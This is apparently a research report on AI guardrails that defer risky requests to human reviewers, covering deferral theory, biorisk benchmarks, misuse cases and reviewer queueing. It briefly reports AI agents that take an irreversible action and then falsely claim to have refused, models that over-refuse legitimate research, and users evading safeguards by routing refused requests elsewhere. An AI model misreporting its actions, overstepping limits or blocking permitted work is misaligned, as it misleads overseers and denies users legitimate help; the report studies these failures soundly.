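The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor, and the distance check limits how dangerous each departure can be. The check depends on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, copying what the mentor did in a similar case, instead of what the mentor would do in this one, adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the cases. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the distance measure would have to put the two spots far apart for the assumption to hold.

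The 2025 paper extends the result to actions that change what happens next, and to learners that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state and chooses their own actions. A learner that ends up in "Hell" while the mentor reaches "Heaven" is therefore still judged against the mentor's result, even if it does its best there. Regret and the number of questions the learner asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

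How much more slowly depends on n, the number of features needed to describe a case. The bound on questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constants, a run of a million steps gives:

| Features (n) | Questions in 1 million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 930,000 |

With ten features, halving the share of steps on which the learner asks for help would take about 4 million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. These are worst-case figures for a learner that starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of labelled cases could improve them considerably. Even so, a guardrail that reads free text needs far more than ten features, and the service in the example sends only about 1,000 of its million daily requests to reviewers.

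### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that uses its own worst case to decide when to ask a mentor for help. The agent holds many models of how the world might work and assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. If the value of that worst result is zero, the lowest possible, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's result in that world would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random margin.

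Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event for the first time, even if its designers never thought to forbid that event. For any such event, the agent has a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Observations made before the event cannot make this model less likely relative to the true one, so if β, the agent's degree of pessimism, is high enough, the model stays among those the agent plans for. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst case of zero reward, and the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

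The β needed depends on w, the probability that the agent gave the doomed copy at the start. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, so if w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. The agent still performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and the chance that it asks approaches zero, but there is no bound on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent is practical to compute only when its set of models is very simple. A small test in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) suggests that a related method can work well in that case. An imitation learner chose restaurants for three fussy clients of an invented travel agency. It asked its demonstrator for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The learner had about half a million models of the demonstrator, one of which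 was exactly right.

Ebtekar and Cohen's version is simpler and comes with a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as some large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. It hands control to the mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random moments that become rarer over time. The mentor's share of the work shrinks slowly. If the agent plans about 100 steps ahead, the schedule in their proof has the mentor in control about 70% of the time at step one million and about a quarter of the time at step one billion.

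A real system could only approximate the agent's predictions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when an approximate agent would still yield at the same moments as the exact one. If the worst reward the agent believes possible is −100, the exact value has to differ from the cut-off by more than 101 times the bound on the prediction error, plus any planning error. With an error bound of 1%, the approximate agent might therefore decide differently when the exact value is within about one unit of the cut-off. It might carry on when the value is just below the cut-off and it should have yielded, or yield needlessly when the value is just above. Making the agent more averse to novelty widens this range.

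### What the proofs assume about the mentor

These theorems compare the learner with its mentor, so they don't show that the learner is safe unless the mentor is. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each step, a learner that matches it perfectly still has a 63% chance of disaster in a million steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The reviewer in the example is far less safe than that, releasing an average of 1.8 of the 9 flagged harmful requests each day and at least one on about 83% of days. Whether real experts do better would have to be measured.

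The mentor's job in the proofs is also easier than a reviewer's. The mentor chooses an action, and Ebtekar and Cohen stress that this requires knowing one safe action, not necessarily recognizing every dangerous one. For a reviewer who can block requests, blocking is always safe against misuse, but blocking everything would defeat the purpose of asking. To release a request, the reviewer has to judge whether somebody else's plan is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

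The mentor also has to be available before the system acts. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) note that giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical as the number of systems grows. They study a learner with no mentor that can either act or abstain, and abstaining is always safe. It can learn cautiously near familiar cases. But they prove that if every case is far from the familiar ones, no method can guarantee good results, because the learner can find out whether acting is harmless or disastrous only by acting. The best policy is then to abstain every time, which for a guardrail means blocking.

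### What unprecedented harms do to the other assumptions

With a new kind of attack, the first assumption to fail is that new cases lie near old ones. If the guardrail recognizes the request as unfamiliar, it asks for help, as the theory intends, but it has to keep asking for as long as new kinds of request arrive. If the request looks like an ordinary question about vaccines, the distance check matches it to a harmless past request and the guardrail doesn't ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner measures distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and they call building such a detector a major open problem.

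An attacker can look for requests that fool the measure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove a version of their theorem for cases chosen by an adversary, but it requires the mentor's rule to come from a more restricted class. This requirement excludes even the class of simple cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1, although they show that some of the classes it excludes are still learnable.

Cohen and Hutter's proof needs no distances, but it protects only against events that have never occurred in the agent's history. If a service has already explained a laboratory technique to a thousand vaccine researchers, explaining it to an attacker in the same words is not a new event in that history, because only what the attacker does afterwards is different. The guarantee therefore suits an agent that causes harm directly better than a chatbot whose users cause the harm.

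Current AI agents may not even ask before they act. A travel agent program told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one should check for a seat before it cancels. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents take the irreversible step first and then claim to have refused. Agents may also lack the information they need. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), when a lookup tool returned only the first matching customer record without mentioning others, the newest models acted as if there were only one. Plaut and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the learner observes everything relevant about its situation.

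### What asking still achieves

Even so, asking for help leaves fewer cases unexamined. Allowing every request in the example would let 10 harmful ones through each day. Reviewing the flagged requests cuts that to 2.8, and blocking them cuts it to 1. How much these reductions matter depends on how many harmful requests there are. The table compares a day in the example with a year at a service that receives one harmful request per decade on average, assuming that any harmful request that gets through does irreparable damage.

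| Chance that at least one gets through | Ten harmful requests a day, over one day | One harmful request a decade, over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Review flagged requests | 94% | 2.8% |
| Block flagged requests | 63% | 1.0% |

At the first service, review hardly changes the chance of disaster, because even a few misses a day make disaster nearly certain. At the second, review cuts the chance by about 70%. The defender's case is therefore strongest for harms that are already very unlikely, provided that the scorer and the reviewer catch as large a share of them as in the example. It is hard to show that they would catch that share for a kind of attack nobody has seen.

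A learner that generalizes from a reviewer's answers can also spread the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly clears one disguised request, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's method treats similar requests as familiar and may allow them without asking. This doesn't count as regret, because the reviewer would have allowed them too. An operator could apply "harmful" verdicts to similar requests but "harmless" verdicts only to the request reviewed. That would contain the mistake, but reviewers would keep receiving requests like those they had already cleared, and the number of questions would no longer fall as the theorems guarantee.

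## Whether human experts judge rare catastrophic harms better than models

The example assumes that the reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests. A real reviewer has to understand the science in a request, decide whether to allow something that could be used for medicine or an attack, and estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. The evidence on how experts compare with AI models is strongest for scientific knowledge and weakest for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

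### Knowledge of the science

The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, measures how well people and models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude, the company's AI model, went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite a result that the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists.

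Their own study compared experts with novices, people with little or no experience of complex biology. On the virology test, novices who could use several 2025 models scored 27.7%, experts working without AI scored 22.2%, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the assisted novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. On molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the assisted novices 25.3%, but models working alone scored 49.2%.

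The experts' scores probably understate their knowledge. Each question on these tests lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies all the true ones. If mistakes on different statements are independent, a score of 22% means that the experts judged between 69% and 86% of the statements correctly. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or AI, though a company could let its reviewers do so.

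A person using a model does not always beat the model alone. On most of the tests, the best model by itself outscored the novices who used models. The clearest exception was a set of hard short-answer questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. However, Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early because some participants had found its questions online. They did not test experts who used models, the combination closest to a reviewer with good software.

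Zhang and colleagues remark in their introduction that human experts can no longer reliably evaluate how well language models perform, though their study did not test this claim. If they are right, deferral would be unreliable, because a reviewer often has to judge whether a model's answer would work.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, a report from the research institute RAND, come closer to measuring it. They had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques, then used software to score the instructions against a detailed rubric. In preliminary checks the software matched human experts who used the same rubric, but Persaud and colleagues say that a firm conclusion needs a more rigorous study. Even that would cover only whether the instructions are right, and a reviewer also has to decide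 whether the requester should get them.

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have more knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests clearly showed the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the company can no longer say this about its current models.

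Written tests leave out the practical side of laboratory work. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomized trial with mid-2025 models found no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' virology lab work. However, so many participants in both groups failed to finish the whole procedure that the trial could easily have missed an effect, and there were signs of improvement on some steps. Scientists also disagree about how much danger a chatbot's answer adds. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes several who think that chatbots alone do not make biological weapons easy to produce, including the virologist Gustavo Palacios, who compares viruses to complex machines. A virologist with years of lab experience may know which correct instructions would still fail in untrained hands. That would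 give them an advantage in judging harm, but the tests above do not measure it.

### Borderline requests

Someone has to decide the correct answers in a test of harm judgment. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 specialists wrote 107 tasks for AI agents. Agents are expected to accept the 61 "Routine" tasks, which come from published research, and refuse the 46 "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional and contain a hidden hazard. In one Red-Team task, the user asks for help producing a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. The request sounds ordinary, and only analyzing the sequence would reveal that the protein is toxic.

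Wintermute and colleagues ran each of 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly all refused published research more often than hidden hazards. Under the cost rule, using a reviewer with that record would be worse than using no reviewer.

Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model could reason about it, and words such as "pathogen" seemed to trigger them. Wintermute and colleagues therefore also asked the models to judge whether each task should go ahead, instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But GPT-5.5 also refused more of the legitimate Routine tasks, rising from 4% on its own judgment when asked to do them to 20% in one setup when asked to judge them.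 These figures are preliminary because the filters left few runs to compare.

Nobody gave the same tasks to human experts who did not know the answers. The 14 specialists knew them because they had put the hazards in the tasks themselves. An expert who opened the attached file and compared the sequence with known toxins would probably do much better than the models, while one who read only the text of the request would have little information to judge by.

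BioTIER, the benchmark by Marshall and colleagues, tests simpler requests. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance, such as how to get around DNA-order screening | 249 | Refuse general users |
| Dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods for engineering viruses | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
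| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Always answer |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the prompts in the first two sets, and the most cautious refused nearly all of them. Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. The cautious models' mistakes were mostly refusals of harmless questions close to dangerous ones. A deferral system would send these borderline questions to a person.

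Software can therefore come close to the experts' line, at least for requests that state plainly what they want, and most models could move closer to it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a language model, refused 62.9% of the catastrophe prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, although the specialists consider the first set more dangerous. With this many prompts the difference could be chance, but Beam clearly did not treat the more dangerous set more strictly. Scores also change quickly, so a comparison between experts and models can be out of date within months. Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts after Google added a filter, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer than before.

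### How far experts agree

If two experts often disagree about a borderline request, the verdict depends on which one reviews it. Neither benchmark was built to measure how often experts disagree. BioTIER's specialists reviewed every prompt in three rounds and included only those that reached consensus. This makes the answer key reliable, but it excludes the prompts that kept dividing the specialists, where a second opinion would matter most.

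Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, had 15 specialists rate a model's answers to questions about bacterial weapons. One scale ran from 0 (definitely safe to publish) to 10 (definitely not safe to publish). Each specialist rated 200 to 400 of the 942 answers, which gives about three to six ratings per answer. For each answer, they took the median rating, discarded ratings more than 2.5 points away from it, and took the median of the rest. They do not report how often the specialists agreed.

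Discarding outliers moved the medians by less than 2%, but it would be a bad habit for a review team. Suppose five experts rate an answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 9. The last expert may have misread the scale, or may be the only one who noticed that the answer solves a problem that has held attackers back. A service concerned with rare catastrophes should ask that expert to explain the rating.

Even a published agreement rate would need careful reading, because reviewers can agree often when nearly every request is harmless. Suppose two reviewers with the example's error rates judge the same flagged requests and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90% of requests, but when one blocks a request, the other will block it only about 14% of the time, because most blocks are false alarms. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be about 0.09.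 It would be much higher for the same reviewers on a test set that was half attacks.

### Research that Anthropic could not classify

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, put them into live virus, and select the most harmful versions in animals. Such work can lead to vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further.

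A platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. It disguised where its traffic came from, and its developers later built a way to send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

The report describes four other cases, including a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and two projects on venoms and toxins with stated medical aims. Anthropic says it does not claim the scientists intended harm. It gives the users' location as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin projects, so it did not have to determine the purpose of that research.

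Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the doubt that remained after its investigation: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The company chose caution because missing a real weapons program could be catastrophic, though this hurt scientists whose work was innocent. The cost rule supports that choice, because with fallible reviewers it favors blocking a possible catastrophe even when the chance of harm is far below 1%.

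Outside specialists were more willing than Anthropic's staff to draw a conclusion. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, called the findings examples of state-sponsored "biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may be right, since he knows the history of such programs far better than most people. But he and Anthropic's staff described much the same cases differently, and no published evidence shows which description is correct.

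More expertise might not help, because researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An expert who questioned one of them would have gotten an honest but misleading answer.

### Accurate answers and dangerous people

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT the previous summer how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate" (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company says it notifies them when it considers a threat credible.

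The experts judged the answers, and their verdict shows that the safeguards let through information they should have stopped. But a novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner could all ask the same frightening question and get the same accurate answer. The report does not say that the experts tried to tell these people apart, or how they would have done so from the text.

People inside the company also disagreed about how strict the safeguards should be. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, while executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. Employees and executives could both accept the experts' verdict on accuracy and still disagree about how often the models should refuse.

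### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 an 18-year-old Canadian described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it, and the company banned the account. On February 10, 2026, eight people were killed and at least 25 wounded in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police identified the account's owner, who died at the scene, as the suspect.

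OpenAI's rule at the time was to notify the police if a user posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company found no sign of credible or imminent planning. The company may have applied the rule correctly. The attack came almost eight months later, so even someone who knew its date would have had trouble calling it imminent in June, and a reviewer with better judgment would have had to apply the same rule.

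The rule has since become more flexible. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context and that mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. It also says that a user may pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. This lets reviewers act more freely on a bad feeling, and police will probably hear about more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

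Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose that OpenAI flagged 1,000 accounts with similar writing in a year and that one of the owners went on to kill. A reviewer who marked every account "no imminent danger" would have been right 999 times, but the press would report only the one time that a colleague who always argued for calling the police was right. The real numbers are not public, so nobody outside the company can say whether the employees who wanted to call the police could tell this account from the others or were just more inclined to report.

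A call to the police may not have prevented the attack. The Independent reports that the suspect already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so officers might have taken the tip seriously, or they might have filed it with what they already knew. The company and the police each held part of the evidence, and nobody combined the parts.

In Anthropic's cases, reviewers may never learn whether they judged a request correctly, because a blocked request leaves no outcome to check. But a single missed attack could lead them to refuse far more than they should.

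### Putting a probability on a catastrophe

Forecasting studies ask experts for probabilities directly, so they give some idea of what experts could contribute to the harm score, which is also a probability. In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Boddie and colleagues asked about 60 specialists how likely a large-scale biological attack was in the next ten years. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%.

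No such attack is publicly known from the decade that followed, which refutes the specialist who was certain but is weak evidence about the other forecasts. A forecaster who put the chance of an attack at 57.5% gave a 42.5% chance of a decade without one, and a forecaster who put it at 1% gave a 99% chance. The absence of an attack therefore raises the odds that the second forecaster was right rather than the first by a factor of only about 2.3.

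The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, compared 80 experts with 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports their median forecasts for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

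| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money for persuasive ones, but the two groups stayed far apart. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of 100. The defer band for a catastrophe with a fallible reviewer is much narrower, with an upper edge only about 23 times its lower edge. If the two groups disagreed about single requests in the same proportion, the superforecasters would allow some requests that the experts would block, and neither group would see a reason to ask for a second opinion on them.

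Accuracy on the tournament's shorter-term questions gives no reason to prefer the higher estimates of extinction risk or the lower ones. In 2025 the institute checked those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. People's accuracy also had no clear relation to how likely they thought extinction was. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in July 2025.

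Experts had the same trouble with AI and biology. The institute surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Most specialists expected no model to do so well on the test before 2030, but results from spring 2025 suggested that one already had.

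Experience will not soon show which of these estimates is more accurate. If one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%, it takes about 57 years without an epidemic to double the odds in favor of the first. A model's estimate would be just as hard to check. Contests between people and models on questions that resolve within months can show which forecasts elections or prices better, but that skill may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

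A reviewer who knew the yearly risk would still not know the risk of a single request. That would require estimating how much of the yearly risk comes from use of the service, and how that part is spread across hundreds of millions of requests a year. No forecasting study has asked experts for these estimates.

### What people add

None of this shows that experts judge rare harms better than models do, and experts also make mistakes when they are tired or trust the software too much. The better argument for asking people is that they can find information the model lacks, for instance by asking a former colleague what a military institute is known for. In the chikungunya case, the institute mattered more than the virology. But a company can also give a model account histories and network data, so experts have this advantage only for information that nobody has put into the system. They lose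 it if they see only the text of a request and have a few minutes to judge it.

People can also be held accountable for their decisions. A banned user can appeal and OpenAI will review the ban, and after Tumbler Ridge the public could ask who had made each decision and under which rule. Nobody can question a harm score in the same way. But accountability does not make a verdict more accurate, and it can introduce bias. A reviewer who will be named in the newspapers after a missed attack, but who never hears from the vaccine researchers they turned away, has good reason to block too much.

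Some of the disagreement is about values, and better prediction would not remove that part. People should settle how much vaccine research is worth giving up to make an attack slightly less likely. Wintermute and colleagues say the acceptable level of dual-use risk depends on human values and institutions, and they take the wide differences between companies' refusal rates as a sign that no consensus exists. They also think a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified scientists should follow different standards.

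Knowing what a mutation does doesn't give a virologist any special right to decide, request by request, how much risk the public should bear. A company, regulator or legislature can settle that trade-off in advance and publish it so that others can criticize it, and reviewers can then apply it. If reviewers apply their own values instead, identical requests may get different answers.

Anthropic drew a related conclusion from its five cases, arguing that a filter cannot reliably judge a user's intent in highly technical subjects, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for users it has vetted. BioTIER's middle set, which verified researchers may ask about but the public may not, rests on the same idea. Human reviewers can check a user's identity, employer and biosafety record with documents and telephone calls. But a mistake in vetting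 is more serious than a mistake about one request, because an attacker who gets through has access until somebody notices.

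## How reviewer capacity limits the number of cases sent

Reviewers can judge only a limited number of requests a day. The service in the example flags about 1,009 requests daily. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 252 hours, or 42 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews and always have another request ready. Since requests arrive seven days a week and most people work five, the service would have to employ about 59 reviewers. A panel of six independent reviewers, which could make review worthwhile even for a catastrophe, would take about 221 reviewers a day, because a harmless request would go through 5.3 reviews on average before someone blocked it or all six cleared it.

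Most of the requests sent to reviewers are false alarms. If the scorer wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%, it would flag about 10,000 requests a day, and the service would need about 417 reviewers to check them. Still only 9 would be harmful, or 0.09% of those flagged, which is below the defer band for a serious harm. Reviewing all the flagged requests would cost about 16,800 units a day and allowing them all would cost 9,000, so the service would do better with no reviewers than with 417, unless it could pick out the riskier requests first.

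### Waiting times

A review team needs spare capacity to keep its queue short. Utilization is the share of time reviewers are busy, which equals the arriving work divided by the team's capacity. Suppose the reviewers work in four six-hour shifts. About 42 flagged requests arrive every hour and each reviewer finishes 4 an hour, so the service needs more than 10.5 reviewers on duty at any moment. The table uses Erlang C, a standard formula for queues with several servers, which assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate and that some reviews take much longer than others.

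| Reviewers on duty | Utilization | Average wait | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 75% | 1 minute | 0.7 |
| 13 | 81% | 2 minutes | 1.6 |
| 12 | 88% | 6 minutes | 4 |
| 11 | 96% | 26 minutes | 18 |

Cutting the number of reviewers from 13 to 11 reduces staff by 15% but makes the average wait more than eleven times as long. When reviewers are busy almost all the time, they have little time to catch up after a busy spell, so delays carry over to later requests.

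The last column is calculated with Little's law. In any stable queue, whatever the order of service, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. With 11 reviewers, 42 requests an hour times an average wait of 0.43 hours gives 18 waiting. An operator can also use the law to estimate the wait from the queue length. If an average of 500 requests are waiting and 42 arrive each hour, the average wait is about 12 hours.

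With 10 reviewers on duty, the team can finish 960 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 49 a day. After a month, about 1,470 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait a day and a half. A burst of traffic can create a similar backlog in an hour. Thirteen reviewers can finish only about 10 more requests an hour than normally arrive, so if an attacker sent 1,000 harmless requests worded to trigger the scorer, the team would need about 100 hours to clear the backlog.

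Sending requests to the right specialist reduces errors, but splitting one team into several small ones also makes each queue slower. For a reviewer who works alone, the same assumptions give an average wait of 15 × u/(1 − u) minutes, where u is utilization. Requests to a lone virologist wait an hour on average if the virologist is busy 80% of the time, and nearly five hours at 95%.

### The price of a review

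When the team can't review every request, the operator has to choose which to review. Suppose the scorer can divide the 1,009 flagged requests into three groups by harm score. The last column uses the costs for a serious harm and shows how much one review saves compared with the better automatic action, before subtracting the review's own cost of 1 unit.

| Group | Requests | Harmful | Better automatic action | Saving per review |
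|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 | 4 | Block | 1.1 |
| Middle score | 300 | 3 | Block | 7.4 |
| Low score | 609 | 2 | Allow | 2.1 |

If the team can do 400 reviews a day, it should review all 300 requests in the middle group and 100 in the low group. The service should block the high group without review, because a reviewer who misses one harmful request in five would improve little on blocking them all. The total loss is then about 3,900 units a day, compared with about 4,000 if the team reviews the highest scores first and about 4,900 if it chooses the 400 at random. Random choice is roughly what happens when a team takes requests in order of arrival and leaves the rest unreviewed.

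The last review the team has time for saves 2.1 units, so the operator can use 2.1 in the cost rule instead of the direct review cost of 1 unit. The defer band for a serious harm then narrows from 0.0019–0.041 to 0.0033–0.035, and the service sends only requests where a review is expected to save at least 2.1 units. The same figure helps the operator decide whether to hire. One more reviewer would do 24 reviews a day, which would save about 51 units and cost 24. If the team could do only 200 reviews, the figure would rise to 7.4 and the band would shrink to almost a single point, near a harm score of 0.01.

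Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this result. If one of two decision-makers can take only a fixed share of cases, the best plan gives it the cases where its advantage in expected performance is largest. With several decision-makers, the best plan subtracts a constant for each one from its expected performance on a case, then picks the one with the highest result. Wu and colleagues measure performance by accuracy in their experiments. Accuracy would be a poor measure for a guardrail, because harm is so rare that allowing every flagged request makes fewer errors than reviewing them.

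For a catastrophe, the cost rule blocks all three groups, so the flagged requests need no reviewers. But the defer band now covers harm scores between 0.0000019 and 0.0000425, which belong to requests that the scorer passes. If even 1% of daily traffic fell into that band, reviewing it would again take about 417 people.

### Planning a team's work

A router that assigns requests one at a time can use up a specialist's time on the wrong case. Suppose a virologist and a generalist each have time for one more request. The virologist has a 95% chance of judging the first request correctly and a 90% chance on the second. The generalist's chances are 90% and 60%. Sending the first request to the virologist looks best until the second arrives and has to go to the generalist. This assignment produces 1.55 correct verdicts on average, while the opposite assignment would produce 1.80.

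Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* by planning a whole batch of cases at once.

1. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the probability that each expert would judge the case correctly. It treats the expert's identity as one of its inputs, so it needs only one expert's verdict per training case.
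3. Training gives more weight to cases where an error costs more.
4. For each batch, the operator states how many cases each person can take. A general-purpose solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions within those limits. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from letting it run for more than 60 seconds.

The limits apply only at the last step, so a manager can change them without retraining anything, for example when a reviewer is ill. Alves and colleagues also train the software on all cases so that it can stand in when experts are unavailable.

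They tested the system on a million computer-generated bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a second model divided these between them. On average, the system's errors, weighted by seriousness, totalled 8.4% less than those of other methods. In the main setting, which treated a miss as about 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the simulated analysts caught about 83% of the fraud among flagged applications and wrongly rejected about 28% of the honest ones. Fraud made up about 11% of the applications the analysts saw, more than ten times the share of harmful requests in the example.

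Alves and colleagues simulated only analysts whose decisions had a lower average loss than rejecting every flagged application. Designers of a guardrail against catastrophe can't assume this about their reviewers, since the reviewer in the example doesn't meet that standard. Planning reviews in batches also makes people wait. If the service planned its reviews once an hour, each batch would contain about 42 requests, and the average request would wait half an hour before planning began.

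Wu and colleagues' method decides each case as it arrives, while learning how accurate each decision-maker is on different kinds of cases. It keeps a running count for each decision-maker, which rises when that decision-maker receives more than its target share of cases and otherwise falls back toward zero. The router multiplies this count by a constant η, set to 0.5 in their experiments, and subtracts the result from the decision-maker's estimated accuracy. If a reviewer's target were 0.1% of traffic, a single review would lower the reviewer's score by about 0.5. Until the count fell again, the next request would go to the reviewer only if their estimated chance of being right exceeded the software's by about 50 percentage points. Ten related attacks in one minute would probably not all be reviewed, so a guardrail would need a much smaller η.

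Tests of the method used images, text and tables, mostly with two AI models sharing the work. In one test, two classifiers trained on tissue images from different hospitals divided the images from a third hospital. With an even split, the method got about 23% of the images wrong, compared with about 16% for a benchmark that had advance access to the test images and no limits on how it divided them. The method did better than random assignment at every division of work. It learns from immediate feedback on whether each verdict was right, which a harm reviewer almost never gets.

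### Sending fewer cases as the queue grows

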